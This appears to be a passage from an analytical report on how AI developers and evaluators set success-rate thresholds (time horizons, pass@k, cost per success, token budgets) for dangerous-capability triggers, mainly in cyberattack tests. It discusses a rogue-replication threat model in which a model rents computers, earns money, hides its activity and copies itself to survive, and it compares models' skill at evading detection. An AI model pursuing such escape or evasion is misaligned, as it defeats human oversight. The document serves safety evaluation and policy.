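According to the note published by METR, estimating a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task length. Arithmetic supports a number of that size, since a model with a true success rate of exactly 99% would complete 300 tasks without a failure only about 5% of the time. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

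METR expects horizons at higher percentages to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. This is reasonable for the rate of growth, but it doesn't establish how long the 99% horizon is now. A figure taken from the far end of the curve depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape.

### The November 2026 update

METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its newest capability measurements. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a gap of 2.4 doublings would take about nine months to close.

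If a working week is 40 hours and the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is still 5.4, the 80% horizon would be a little over seven hours. With the ratio estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, it would be about three hours. Either way, these models are outside the range that METR's November 2025 argument covered.

The update also includes work that a program can't easily score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a week's work in every kind of research.

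The difference between benchmark work and real work may matter more than the choice between 50% and 80%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Those ratios are about five doublings, twice as many as separate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% and 80% horizons. However, the METR-style figures are reconstructed from a different capability index, so the conversion may account for some of the discrepancy.

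### Choosing a percentage for threats that need sustained autonomy

The best argument for the 50% horizon is that evaluators can measure it more precisely than the 80% horizon, and a trigger based on it fires earlier. It also suits work that someone can check easily. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, presents the view that a 50% success rate is transformative when a researcher reviews the output and discards the failures. The same passage puts the necessary rate between 95% and 99.9% when the output goes straight to customers.

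Speeding up AI research can involve both kinds of work. Suppose a person reviews each of the model's attempts at a task, always spots failures, and has the model try again until it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the person reviews 1/p attempts on average. If each review takes a fraction r of the time the task normally takes, the work can go at most p/r times as fast as before. When r is a tenth, that limit is 5 times as fast at p = 50%, 8 times at 80% and 9.8 times at 98%.

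None of these reaches the tenfold speed-up in METR's threat. If a program can do most of the checking and r falls to 2%, even a 50% success rate allows a speed-up of up to 25 times. For this threat, the time spent checking matters more than whether the 50% or 80% horizon is used. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the model may still succeed on its next try at a task it has failed, and METR's data suggest that it often won't.

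Rogue replication is a better argument for a high success threshold. A model on its own might have to rent computers, earn money and hide its activity for weeks, and one serious mistake could expose it. If it must complete ten different tasks in a row, an 80% chance on each gives it only an 11% chance overall. A 50% chance overall requires about 93% on each, as with pass^10. If each task takes a person eight hours, the curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max implies that a model would need a 50% horizon of about 200 hours to reach 93%. This figure is rough because it comes from a part of the curve that METR can't measure well.

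Treating the threat as a chain of tasks that must all succeed may also be too strict. A model can notice and correct some mistakes, and it could copy itself so that only one copy has to survive. As with pass@100, a small chance of survival for each copy could then be enough. However, the copies' chances probably wouldn't be independent, since they share the same weaknesses and discovering one would alert defenders.

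Running more copies of the model also won't help if a plan requires a kind of work the model never succeeds at. An evaluator would learn more from testing each necessary step many times than from a single time horizon.

A developer could still use the 50% horizon for a threat that requires high reliability by choosing a longer task. On GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's curve, a trigger at 50% success on 43-hour tasks would fire at about the same time as one at 80% on eight-hour tasks. The developer would need good measurements of performance on very long tasks, though, and would have to check the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons again for each new model. With the ratio estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% trigger would need tasks of about 110 hours to match 80% on eight-hour tasks.

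## Cyberattack tests where retries are cheap

A model that a criminal uses to break into company networks can be less reliable than one that has to survive on its own, because a failed attempt may waste only computing time. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for developers such as OpenAI, therefore argues that evaluators should report how much a success costs as well as how often it happens. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives one leading model's results on two challenges.

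| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

### The price of a success

Irregular defines the expected cost per success as the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes, which is the same as

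expected cost per success = cost per run / p

With p = 1.7%, a success takes 59 runs on average, and 59 runs at $3.81 cost about $224. An attacker who spent exactly that much would have a 64% chance of at least one success. To find the number of runs for any other chance q, the pass@k formula can be solved for k:

k = ln(1 − q)/ln(1 − p)

| Challenge | 67% chance of a success | 80% chance of a success |
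|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic scheme | 65 runs, $248 | 94 runs, $358 |
| Network and known flaw | 27 runs, $1,085 | 38 runs, $1,527 |

These are upper limits, because an attacker can stop at the first success. Someone willing to pay for up to 65 runs of the cryptographic challenge would spend about $150 on average.

When p is small, an attacker needs a budget of about 1.11 times the expected cost per success for a 67% chance of succeeding, and about 1.61 times for an 80% chance. Raising the requirement from 67% to 80% therefore adds about 45% to the attacker's cost, or $110 on the cryptographic challenge.

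A Bookmark panel that applied RP67 to single attempts would judge the cryptographic challenge far too hard for this model, because the model's 1.7% success rate is 4.8 logits below the required 67%. But repeated attempts costing $248 in total would give the model a two-in-three chance of solving it.

The cost estimate is only as certain as the success rate it is based on. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, but one success in 24 would produce the reported 4.16%. If that was the result, p could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost per success from $190 to $38,000.

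If a model never succeeds, the formula gives no estimate. Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up, since a task unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. The spending also sets a lower limit on the expected cost per success. After n straight failures, p could still be as high as about 3/n, so the expected cost is at least about a third of the money spent. An evaluator who spent $10,000 without a success could say with 95% confidence that a success costs more than about $3,300 on average. Irregular treats zero successes as a likely limit of the model's capability, but that is convincing only if the evaluator spent much more than an attacker could afford.

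Prices also change. Irregular notes that a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests publishing token counts alongside dollar amounts. Price differences between models can be even larger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models in simulated company networks, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one such attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The price of one Claude attempt would buy 71 DeepSeek attempts.

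Cheap attempts are only useful if some of them can succeed. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had never completed the attack. But on easier tasks that both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Irregular sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in advising that spending on them be proportional to the damage misuse could cause. The formula is just division, and anyone with the run costs and results can check it.

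### Retries against a live target

Irregular argues that expected cost matters most when a group with little money attacks many systems, can retry without consequences and doesn't need every attempt to work. For a state-backed group attacking one particular live system, Irregular considers a high chance of success within a few attempts more important than cost. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system, or permanently close the path the attacker was using. It may also have legal or political consequences.

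A simple model shows how quickly the value of retries falls. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance d of closing the path, and the attacker keeps trying until they get in or the path closes. Each attempt ends the contest with a success with probability p, or with a closed path with probability d(1 − p). The overall chance of success is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

chance of getting in = p/(p + d(1 − p))

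| Chance that a failure closes the path | Gets in if p = 1.7% | Gets in if p = 30% | p needed for a 67% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 98% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 15% | 81% | 16.9% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 46% | 50.4% |
| 100% | 1.7% | 30% | 67% |

Unlimited retries add −ln(d) logits to the single-attempt success rate, where d is the probability that a failure closes the path. If one failure in ten closes the path, retries add 2.30 logits, which is less than the 2.85 logits that ten safe attempts add at RP67. If every failure closes the path, retries add nothing and the single-attempt criterion is the right one.

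An attacker who loses one target can move on to the next. With p = 1.7% and d = 10%, the chance of breaking into at least one of ten similar networks is about 80%. This assumes that losing one target doesn't affect the attacker's chances with the others. If the first victim warns the others, or the software's maker fixes the flaw, the attacker may lose all ten at once.

An attacker's chance of success can also depend on whether they retry one network or try many. Suppose a model always breaks into the 1.7% of networks that have a particular weakness and never into the rest. Retrying the same network would be useless, but an attacker who tried 65 different networks would have a 67% chance of getting into at least one. An evaluator who reruns a model on one test network therefore learns only about retries against that network, and needs to test many different networks to learn about an attacker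 who targets many.

Most published tests can't supply a value for d because failed attempts have no consequences. One of AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. At p = 30%, four attempts, each on a fresh copy of the network, would give a 76% chance of at least one success. Four attempts on a real company's network might give a much lower chance, because defenders could detect the first attempt and block the rest.

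In Irregular's more recent tests, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's average success rate on long attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the evasion tasks in a separate set of short challenges, the two models scored 52% and 51%. Skill at attacking may have improved faster than skill at avoiding detection, but the evidence is limited because the set has only 22 challenges in total.

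### More tokens per attempt

Evaluators set the price and length of an attempt, held fixed so far, by limiting how many tokens or steps a model may use. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published a joint study of how much these limits matter.

For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular each ran models from November 2025 and earlier on a selection of their own unpublished cyberattack tasks, with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is a single step of the model's work. Fifty million tokens are far more than a model can process at once, so AISI added a tool that condensed the earlier part of the attempt.

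Success rates kept rising as the token budget grew, and they rose more for the newer models. In AISI's results, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the full 50 million available cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a criminal with modest funds could afford such attempts.

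AISI acknowledges that the study's samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to measure success rates precisely, and that the researchers couldn't fully separate the models' contribution from that of the surrounding software. Later evidence supports the main finding. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten models on 71 of AISI's cyberattack tasks, with five attempts per task. All ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

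A higher token limit makes each attempt more likely to succeed, but failed attempts also use more tokens. The joint study therefore calculated the cost per success at many different limits on a set of difficult challenges. At a very low limit, almost no attempts succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts in which the model is stuck or has already made a fatal mistake. AISI suggests looking for the limit with the lowest cost per success.

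Measuring the cost per success at a single step limit can be very misleading, as Irregular's network challenge shows. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, but the average run cost $40.18 because failed runs continued to the 1,000-step limit. If every run had stopped at about $7 and the same ones had succeeded, the expected cost per success would have been about $170 instead of $965. The $170 estimate is too optimistic because it uses a limit chosen after seeing which runs succeeded, but an attacker who learned when to give up could still save a lot of money.

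### One long attempt or 25 short ones

AISI illustrates the effect of the token budget with hypothetical figures, in which a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The larger budget would also allow 25 of the short attempts. The 5% average doesn't determine whether that would be a better use of the tokens, as three imaginary sets of tasks show.

| How the 5% average arises | At least one success in 25 short attempts | One long attempt |
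|---|---|---|
| p = 5% on every task | 72% | 30% |
| p = 25% on a fifth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 20% | 30% |
| p = 100% on a twentieth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 5% | 30% |

If every task had p = 5%, an evaluator who ran one long attempt would greatly underestimate what an attacker could do with the same money. If short attempts can never solve most of the tasks, an evaluator who ran many short ones would also greatly underestimate the attacker. The averages for cyberattack tasks probably hide many tasks that short attempts can never solve. The 8% of AISI's tasks that models solved only with more than 10 million tokens are likely examples, although a few very lucky short attempts might have solved some of them.

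Long attacks seem to need a minimum amount of work. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones network with a budget below 30 million tokens, so 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each would almost certainly all fail there.

AISI also looked for the fewest tokens any model had needed for each of 78 cyberattack tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time a person needs for the task. Models needed thousands of tokens for tasks that take a person a minute, millions for tasks that take an hour, and billions for tasks that take a week. Individual tasks varied widely around the trend, and the minimum may fall as models become more efficient. But if the token budget is well below the minimum, p is close to zero, and no realistic k makes success likely.

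McFadyen and colleagues directly compared the two ways of using a budget. Splitting it among several attempts helped most with questions that a model can answer without using a computer, and least with work that builds on earlier steps, such as programming. They didn't make this comparison on cyberattack tasks, but breaking into a network also builds on earlier steps, since a model that starts again loses every password and foothold it has gained.

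### What counts as one attempt

A single attempt can include retries. In the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, a model could submit up to 999 answers within one run. In one version, the model learned after each answer whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. Allowing more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points on five benchmarks in mathematics, programming, medicine and expert knowledge. The cyberattack tests used a very similar procedure, in which the model learned whether it had completed the task.

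That feedback is fairly realistic for an attack, because an intruder can usually tell whether a password works. But an evaluator who reports pass@5 for such runs has allowed the model many more than five tries at the answer. If a real system locks an account after three wrong passwords, the test is easier than the real attack.

McFadyen and colleagues also count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, to exclude lucky one-off successes. Irregular's cryptographic challenge, with p = 1.7%, would meet this rule only about 0.3% of the time. A model needs a p of about 40% to meet it two times in three. The rule makes sense for comparing generations of models, but an attacker who can keep retrying needs only one success.

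The token limit also changes time horizons. For the best models in its mid-2026 analysis, AISI estimated an 80% horizon on cyberattack tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and 14 hours with 50 million. That difference is 2.8 doublings, slightly more than the 2.4 between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% and 80% horizons on software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that horizons measured at the lower limit had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a developer that tested with 2.5 million tokens would reach a 14-hour trigger about 13 months after one that tested with 50 million. Newer models have improved faster than that, so the delay may now be shorter.

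Larger budgets made much less difference in METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks. Evaluators therefore have to test several budgets on the tasks that concern them.

AISI has good reason to keep the low token limit for tracking progress between old and new models. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons, because the longest task takes a person only 12 hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks even when limited to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and at the sixth once AISI removed the limit. But the limit is a poor basis for a capability trigger, which should reflect what an attacker could achieve with the money available.

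A developer that bases a capability trigger on repeated attempts needs to state the budget per attempt as well as the number of attempts, k. "At least one success in ten attempts" could mean 20 million tokens in total or 500 million, depending on whether each attempt gets 2 million or 50 million. The developer should also say whether the model starts each attempt afresh, how many answers it may submit, and what happens in the test when it sets off an alarm. A fixed token count makes results easier to compare over the years, but a fixed amount of money better describes an attacker, who can buy more tokens as prices fall.

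### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results from a much harder simulated network, with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it. They had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the research division's Windows systems.

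*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve straight successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra's p is above 67%, because the lowest value compatible with them at the 5% level is 78%. Showing that p is above 80% would take 14 straight successes. GPT-6 Astra's result depends partly on leaving out unfinished runs. Leaving out a run is reasonable if the test equipment broke down, but a run that stopped because it used up its time or money would be a failure at that budget.

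Under the joint study's 50-million-token limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have missed RP67 on single attempts, assuming it worked in the same way. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the model's median run used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours, so at most half of its runs would have succeeded within the limit.

The median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Since every finished run succeeded, the expected cost per success equals the average cost of a run, which may differ from the median if a few runs were very expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

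GPT-6.2 Astra's expected cost per success, $168, is close to the $224 in Irregular's cryptographic challenge, but an attacker facing a live target would much prefer the more reliable model. If half of all failures blocked further attempts, an attacker with p = 1.7% would get in about 3% of the time, and one with p = 78% about 88% of the time. Expected cost per success doesn't show this difference, so it should be reported together with p.

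Success rates on Zero Energy may still overstate what the models could do to a well-defended company. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and one of Windows' protections, and a mistake in the router's settings let a model reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI was there to respond to incidents. Each run lasted many hours, which would have given a security team time to notice the intruder and shut it out.

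## How AI developers count a cyber challenge as solved

AISI published how many of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs succeeded. AI developers' safety reports often give a coarser figure, the number of challenges a model solved, and developers define "solved" differently. Many of these challenges are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text called the flag. A program checks the flag, so it is usually clear whether an attempt succeeded, but it is often less clear how many attempts the model had.

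### A success rule and a required number

A developer that bases a capability trigger on cyber challenges needs to decide what counts as solving each challenge, such as one success in ten attempts, and how many solved challenges require it to act.

The table shows how many of twelve challenges a model would solve on average if one success were enough and the model had the same single-attempt success rate, p, on all twelve.

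| Attempts per challenge | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 2.6 | 8.6 | 11.8 |
| 75 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Suppose a developer has to act once a model solves six of the twelve challenges. A model with a 10% chance of solving each challenge per attempt has about a 0.05% chance of reaching six with one attempt per challenge and a 92% chance with ten. This difference is usually smaller on real challenges, which differ in difficulty.

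### OpenAI's move from pass@12 to working exploits

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level for cyber capability. A model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November 2026 decision that both GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations used in this decision separately from those included only for information.

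GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. In August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that level, and in September it decided that the model had reached it. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI based this decision on benchmarks and expert tests taken together. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

The benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use different success rules. In SRE-Bench, a model analyses 262 compiled programs without seeing their source code, and solves a challenge only if it meets all six objectives. OpenAI measures both pass@1 and pass@4. GPT-6 Astra's pass@4 was 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A pass@4 of 99.2% is compatible with an average single-attempt success rate from about 70%, if the rate is the same for every program, to 99.2%, if the model solves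 the same programs on every attempt. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the range is 25% to 69%.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It divides the work on each flaw into 16 milestones and pools the results of five attempts. A model gets full marks for a flaw if any attempt ends with the model running code of its choice. Otherwise, it gets credit for every milestone that at least one attempt reached. If one attempt reaches eight milestones and another reaches four others, the model gets credit for twelve.

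GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks the model's knowledge of old vulnerabilities may have inflated the result. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 more recently disclosed flaws. GPT-6 Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

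The expert tests came closest to the wording of the Critical level. OpenAI's staff gave GPT-6 Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard tools, but no advice. The model could direct up to 64 copies of itself. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the browser's usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On a hardened operating system, it needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

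OpenAI describes one success per target in these tests but does not report how many runs failed. The number of attempts is also hard to define when 64 copies can pursue different ideas within a single run.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had relied on more conventional tests for the High level. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes 63 capture-the-flag challenges, which the company chose because an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, rarely solved them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%, above the threshold for High. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't include the number of attempts. Solving 61 of the 63 would give 96.8%, so the score probably averages several attempts or leaves out some challenges.

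Earlier OpenAI system cards used pass@12 for capture-the-flag challenges, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model with an 8.8% chance of success per attempt has a 67% chance of solving a challenge under that rule. Readers can't compare an old score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 96.7% unless they know how many attempts the newer model had, and the challenges have also changed.

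The GPT-5.6 tests also included 34 challenges from CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks web applications that have real vulnerabilities. OpenAI scored these with pass@1, averaged over three attempts, to measure consistency. A consistent model finds flaws more cheaply and may avoid defences that detect large numbers of attempts. By September, OpenAI had retired both tests because its models had nearly reached the maximum score.

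### Averages instead of counts

Anthropic has also used pass@1 to test its models on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions, averaging the results over 10 or 30 trials of each challenge. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a pass@1 of 100% on the 35 challenges that Anthropic ran.

When a model scores 100%, the choice of success rule hardly matters, because a model that succeeds on every trial also gets full marks under pass@10 or pass^10. Ten successes in ten trials are still compatible with a true success probability (p) of 74% on that challenge, and thirty in thirty with a p of 90%. The larger problem is that developers can no longer use Cybench to tell whether the next model is better.

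When a model doesn't succeed on every attempt, its average success rate and the number of challenges it solves at least once can give quite different impressions. Irregular, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, reports both. On its long attack scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of ten at least once, with an average success rate of 27%, and GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten, with an average of 59%. Both models would have met a trigger that required at least one success on half the scenarios, but only GPT-6 Astra would have met one that required an average success rate of 50%.

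In July, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's shorter challenges at least once, but Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved only 20. Yet the average success rate on the vulnerability research tasks in this set rose from 91% to 100%. Irregular may have changed its set-up between the tests, but a newer model can also be more reliable on most challenges and still miss one or two that an older model sometimes solved.

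Counting a challenge as solved after one success can obscure large differences in how often models succeed. In AISI's tests of earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in two of ten attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in seven. Both models would count as having solved it under this rule.

### Google's 11 of 12, with 75 attempts each

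Google has used both a critical capability level and a lower alert threshold, which gives early warning of that level, in its cyber tests. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines the critical capability level for cyberattacks as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

Google and an outside partner built 50 challenges, of which 12 count as hard. These test single steps at the level of an experienced professional, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and exceeded the alert threshold.

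Google also tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 newer challenges, each a complete attack. For example, a model might have to explore a system, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro didn't complete any of them from start to finish. After its cybersecurity experts reviewed the results, Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

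A challenge counts as solved if at least one attempt captures the flag. Google's report gives a range of 10 to 200 attempts per challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and an appendix lists 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. With 75 attempts, a model with only a 1.5% chance of success per attempt has about a two-thirds chance of solving a challenge.

A model with about a 3% chance of success per attempt on every hard challenge would solve 11 of the 12 on average. Gemini 3 Pro may have been much more reliable than that, but the number of challenges solved can't show whether it was.

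Gemini 3 Pro could take more than the 40 steps that earlier models were allowed, and it had extra tools, including web search. Google therefore warns that the results are not strictly comparable. It considers measuring its newest models accurately more important than keeping the historical series consistent, which is reasonable for a safety test. The jump from 6 to 11 didn't come from giving Gemini 3 Pro more attempts than all its predecessors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts per challenge and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200, although Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had only 50 on hard ones.

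Google's report doesn't state how many challenges a model must solve to reach the alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, and the 2.5 models solved six hard challenges, so the number may have been six or lower. However, Google has since revised its framework and dropped some other cyber tests, so the rule may have changed too.

If solving six challenges were enough, a model with 75 attempts per challenge would reach that number on average with a p of 0.9%. Raising the requirement to eleven would increase the necessary p to 3.3%, still less than the 6.7% needed to solve six challenges with ten attempts each. In this case, cutting the attempts from 75 to 10 tightens the trigger more than nearly doubling the required number of challenges does.

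Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero on the 13 newer challenges is informative because a single success would have counted as solving a challenge. If the model also had 75 attempts at each of these, it failed all 975, and its average probability of success per attempt was probably below 0.3%. Its probability on any one challenge could still have been as high as 3.9%. The experts' conclusion also depends on whether the 13 challenges resemble the attacks that would cause severe harm, which more attempts can't establish.

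### What the developers fix in advance

The table compares the rules, with the newest results first.

| Developer and test | Date | What earns credit | Attempts per challenge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SRE-Bench | September 2026 | Full solution in at least one attempt | 4 | 99.2% |
| OpenAI, ExploitBench | September 2026 | Milestones pooled across attempts | 5 | 100% |
| OpenAI, capture-the-flag | July 2026 | Retrieving the flag | Not stated | 96.7% |
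| Anthropic, Cybench | April 2026 | Share of attempts that succeed | 10 or 30 | 100% |
| Google, older hard challenges | November 2025 | At least one success | 75 | 11 of 12 |
| Google, complete attacks | November 2025 | At least one success | Probably 75 | 0 of 13 |

The similar scores reported by Google (11 of 12, or 92%), OpenAI (96.7%) and Anthropic (100%) don't show that the three models were about equally capable. A model with p = 10% on every challenge would score 10% under Anthropic's rule and almost 100% under Google's. The challenges, tools and step limits also differ.

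These rules appear in reports on particular models, and the developers' general policies are much less specific. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires exploits in "many" hardened systems but doesn't specify a success rate, a number of attempts or a budget. Google's current framework defines alert thresholds using test results, expert assessments and other information. It doesn't specify a number of attempts, a budget or how many challenges a model must solve, though Google aims to give models "appropriate" computing power and supporting software.

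Google can also move an alert threshold if progress is so fast that the safety buffer is no longer adequate, or if a model crosses the threshold but is still far from the critical level. This is useful when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets a developer relax a trigger after seeing the result.

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google then revised its framework to reflect real-world harm more closely, and Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold under the new version. Google kept its safeguards in place anyway.

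Both companies partly make up for vague thresholds by acting before they are sure a model has crossed one. If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards accordingly. OpenAI strengthened its controls on GPT-6 Astra while it was still unsure whether the model was at the Critical level. A developer that honestly applies such a rule can't use a shortage of attempts as a reason to do nothing.

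Developers could make their results much easier to compare by publishing the number of successes and attempts for each challenge, along with the budget per attempt. If Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had succeeded 3 times in 75 on one challenge and 60 times in 75 on another, readers could estimate pass@1, pass@12 or any other criterion. These figures would also show progress that a count of solved challenges misses. A model that has solved 11 of 12 challenges can add only one more to its count, but its success rates on the 11 it has already solved might still rise from 2% to 80%.

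A developer's policy should also set k, the budget, the success rule and the required number before testing begins, so that the developer can't choose the most convenient criterion afterwards. The policy could let the developer raise the budget for newer models, since attackers will have more computing power too.

### When one success should count

The main argument for counting a challenge as solved after a single success is that attackers can retry, as long as failed attempts use few resources and don't alert anyone. OpenAI also says its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more. A model that succeeds once in 75 attempts in a developer's test might succeed much more often when used by someone with better tools. Google increased the number of attempts for newer models specifically to detect abilities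 that rarely show up.

A single success matters more when it produces something reusable. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a browser and writes a working exploit, an attacker can use that exploit against many computers until the browser's maker fixes the flaw. OpenAI's decision to treat one working exploit per target as serious evidence therefore seems right, even without a success rate.

A single genuine success in 75 attempts may be lucky, but it still shows that the model can solve the challenge, and an attacker could be just as lucky. False successes are a bigger problem, because their number grows with the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of capturing the flag through a fault in the test. With 75 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 31%, so a model with no real ability would appear to solve almost four of twelve challenges on average.

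Developers can check for unintended shortcuts by reading the successful runs. Gemini 3 Pro found such shortcuts on 2 of the 11 challenges it solved. Google's experts examined the transcripts, decided that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both as solved. In ExploitGym, one of OpenAI's tests, an AI judge has to confirm that the model used the intended flaw.

A better objection to counting a single success is that it is weak evidence of practical usefulness. Google wants its tests to measure how much a model would reduce the average cost of an attack. A model that succeeds once in 75 attempts needs about 75 times as many attempts per success as one that always succeeds, but both count as having solved the challenge.

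Google makes a similar distinction in its tests of AI research skills. On most tasks, it scores a model on the best of 16 attempts. On one task, the model has no access to its scores and couldn't pick out its best attempt, so Google uses the average instead. A captured flag is easy to recognise, which supports counting the best of many attempts on isolated challenges, but an attacker on a real network can't always try 75 times and keep only the success.

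A one-success rule suits an alert threshold, because a false alarm there leads only to a closer look. It also suits the critical level for work that can be done in private and reused, such as finding flaws and writing exploits. For attacks that have to work against a defended network, the success rate on complete attacks is better evidence. A developer that waits for a high rate should allow for attackers getting more out of the model than its own testers did.

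## Majority voting and expert consensus in biology tests

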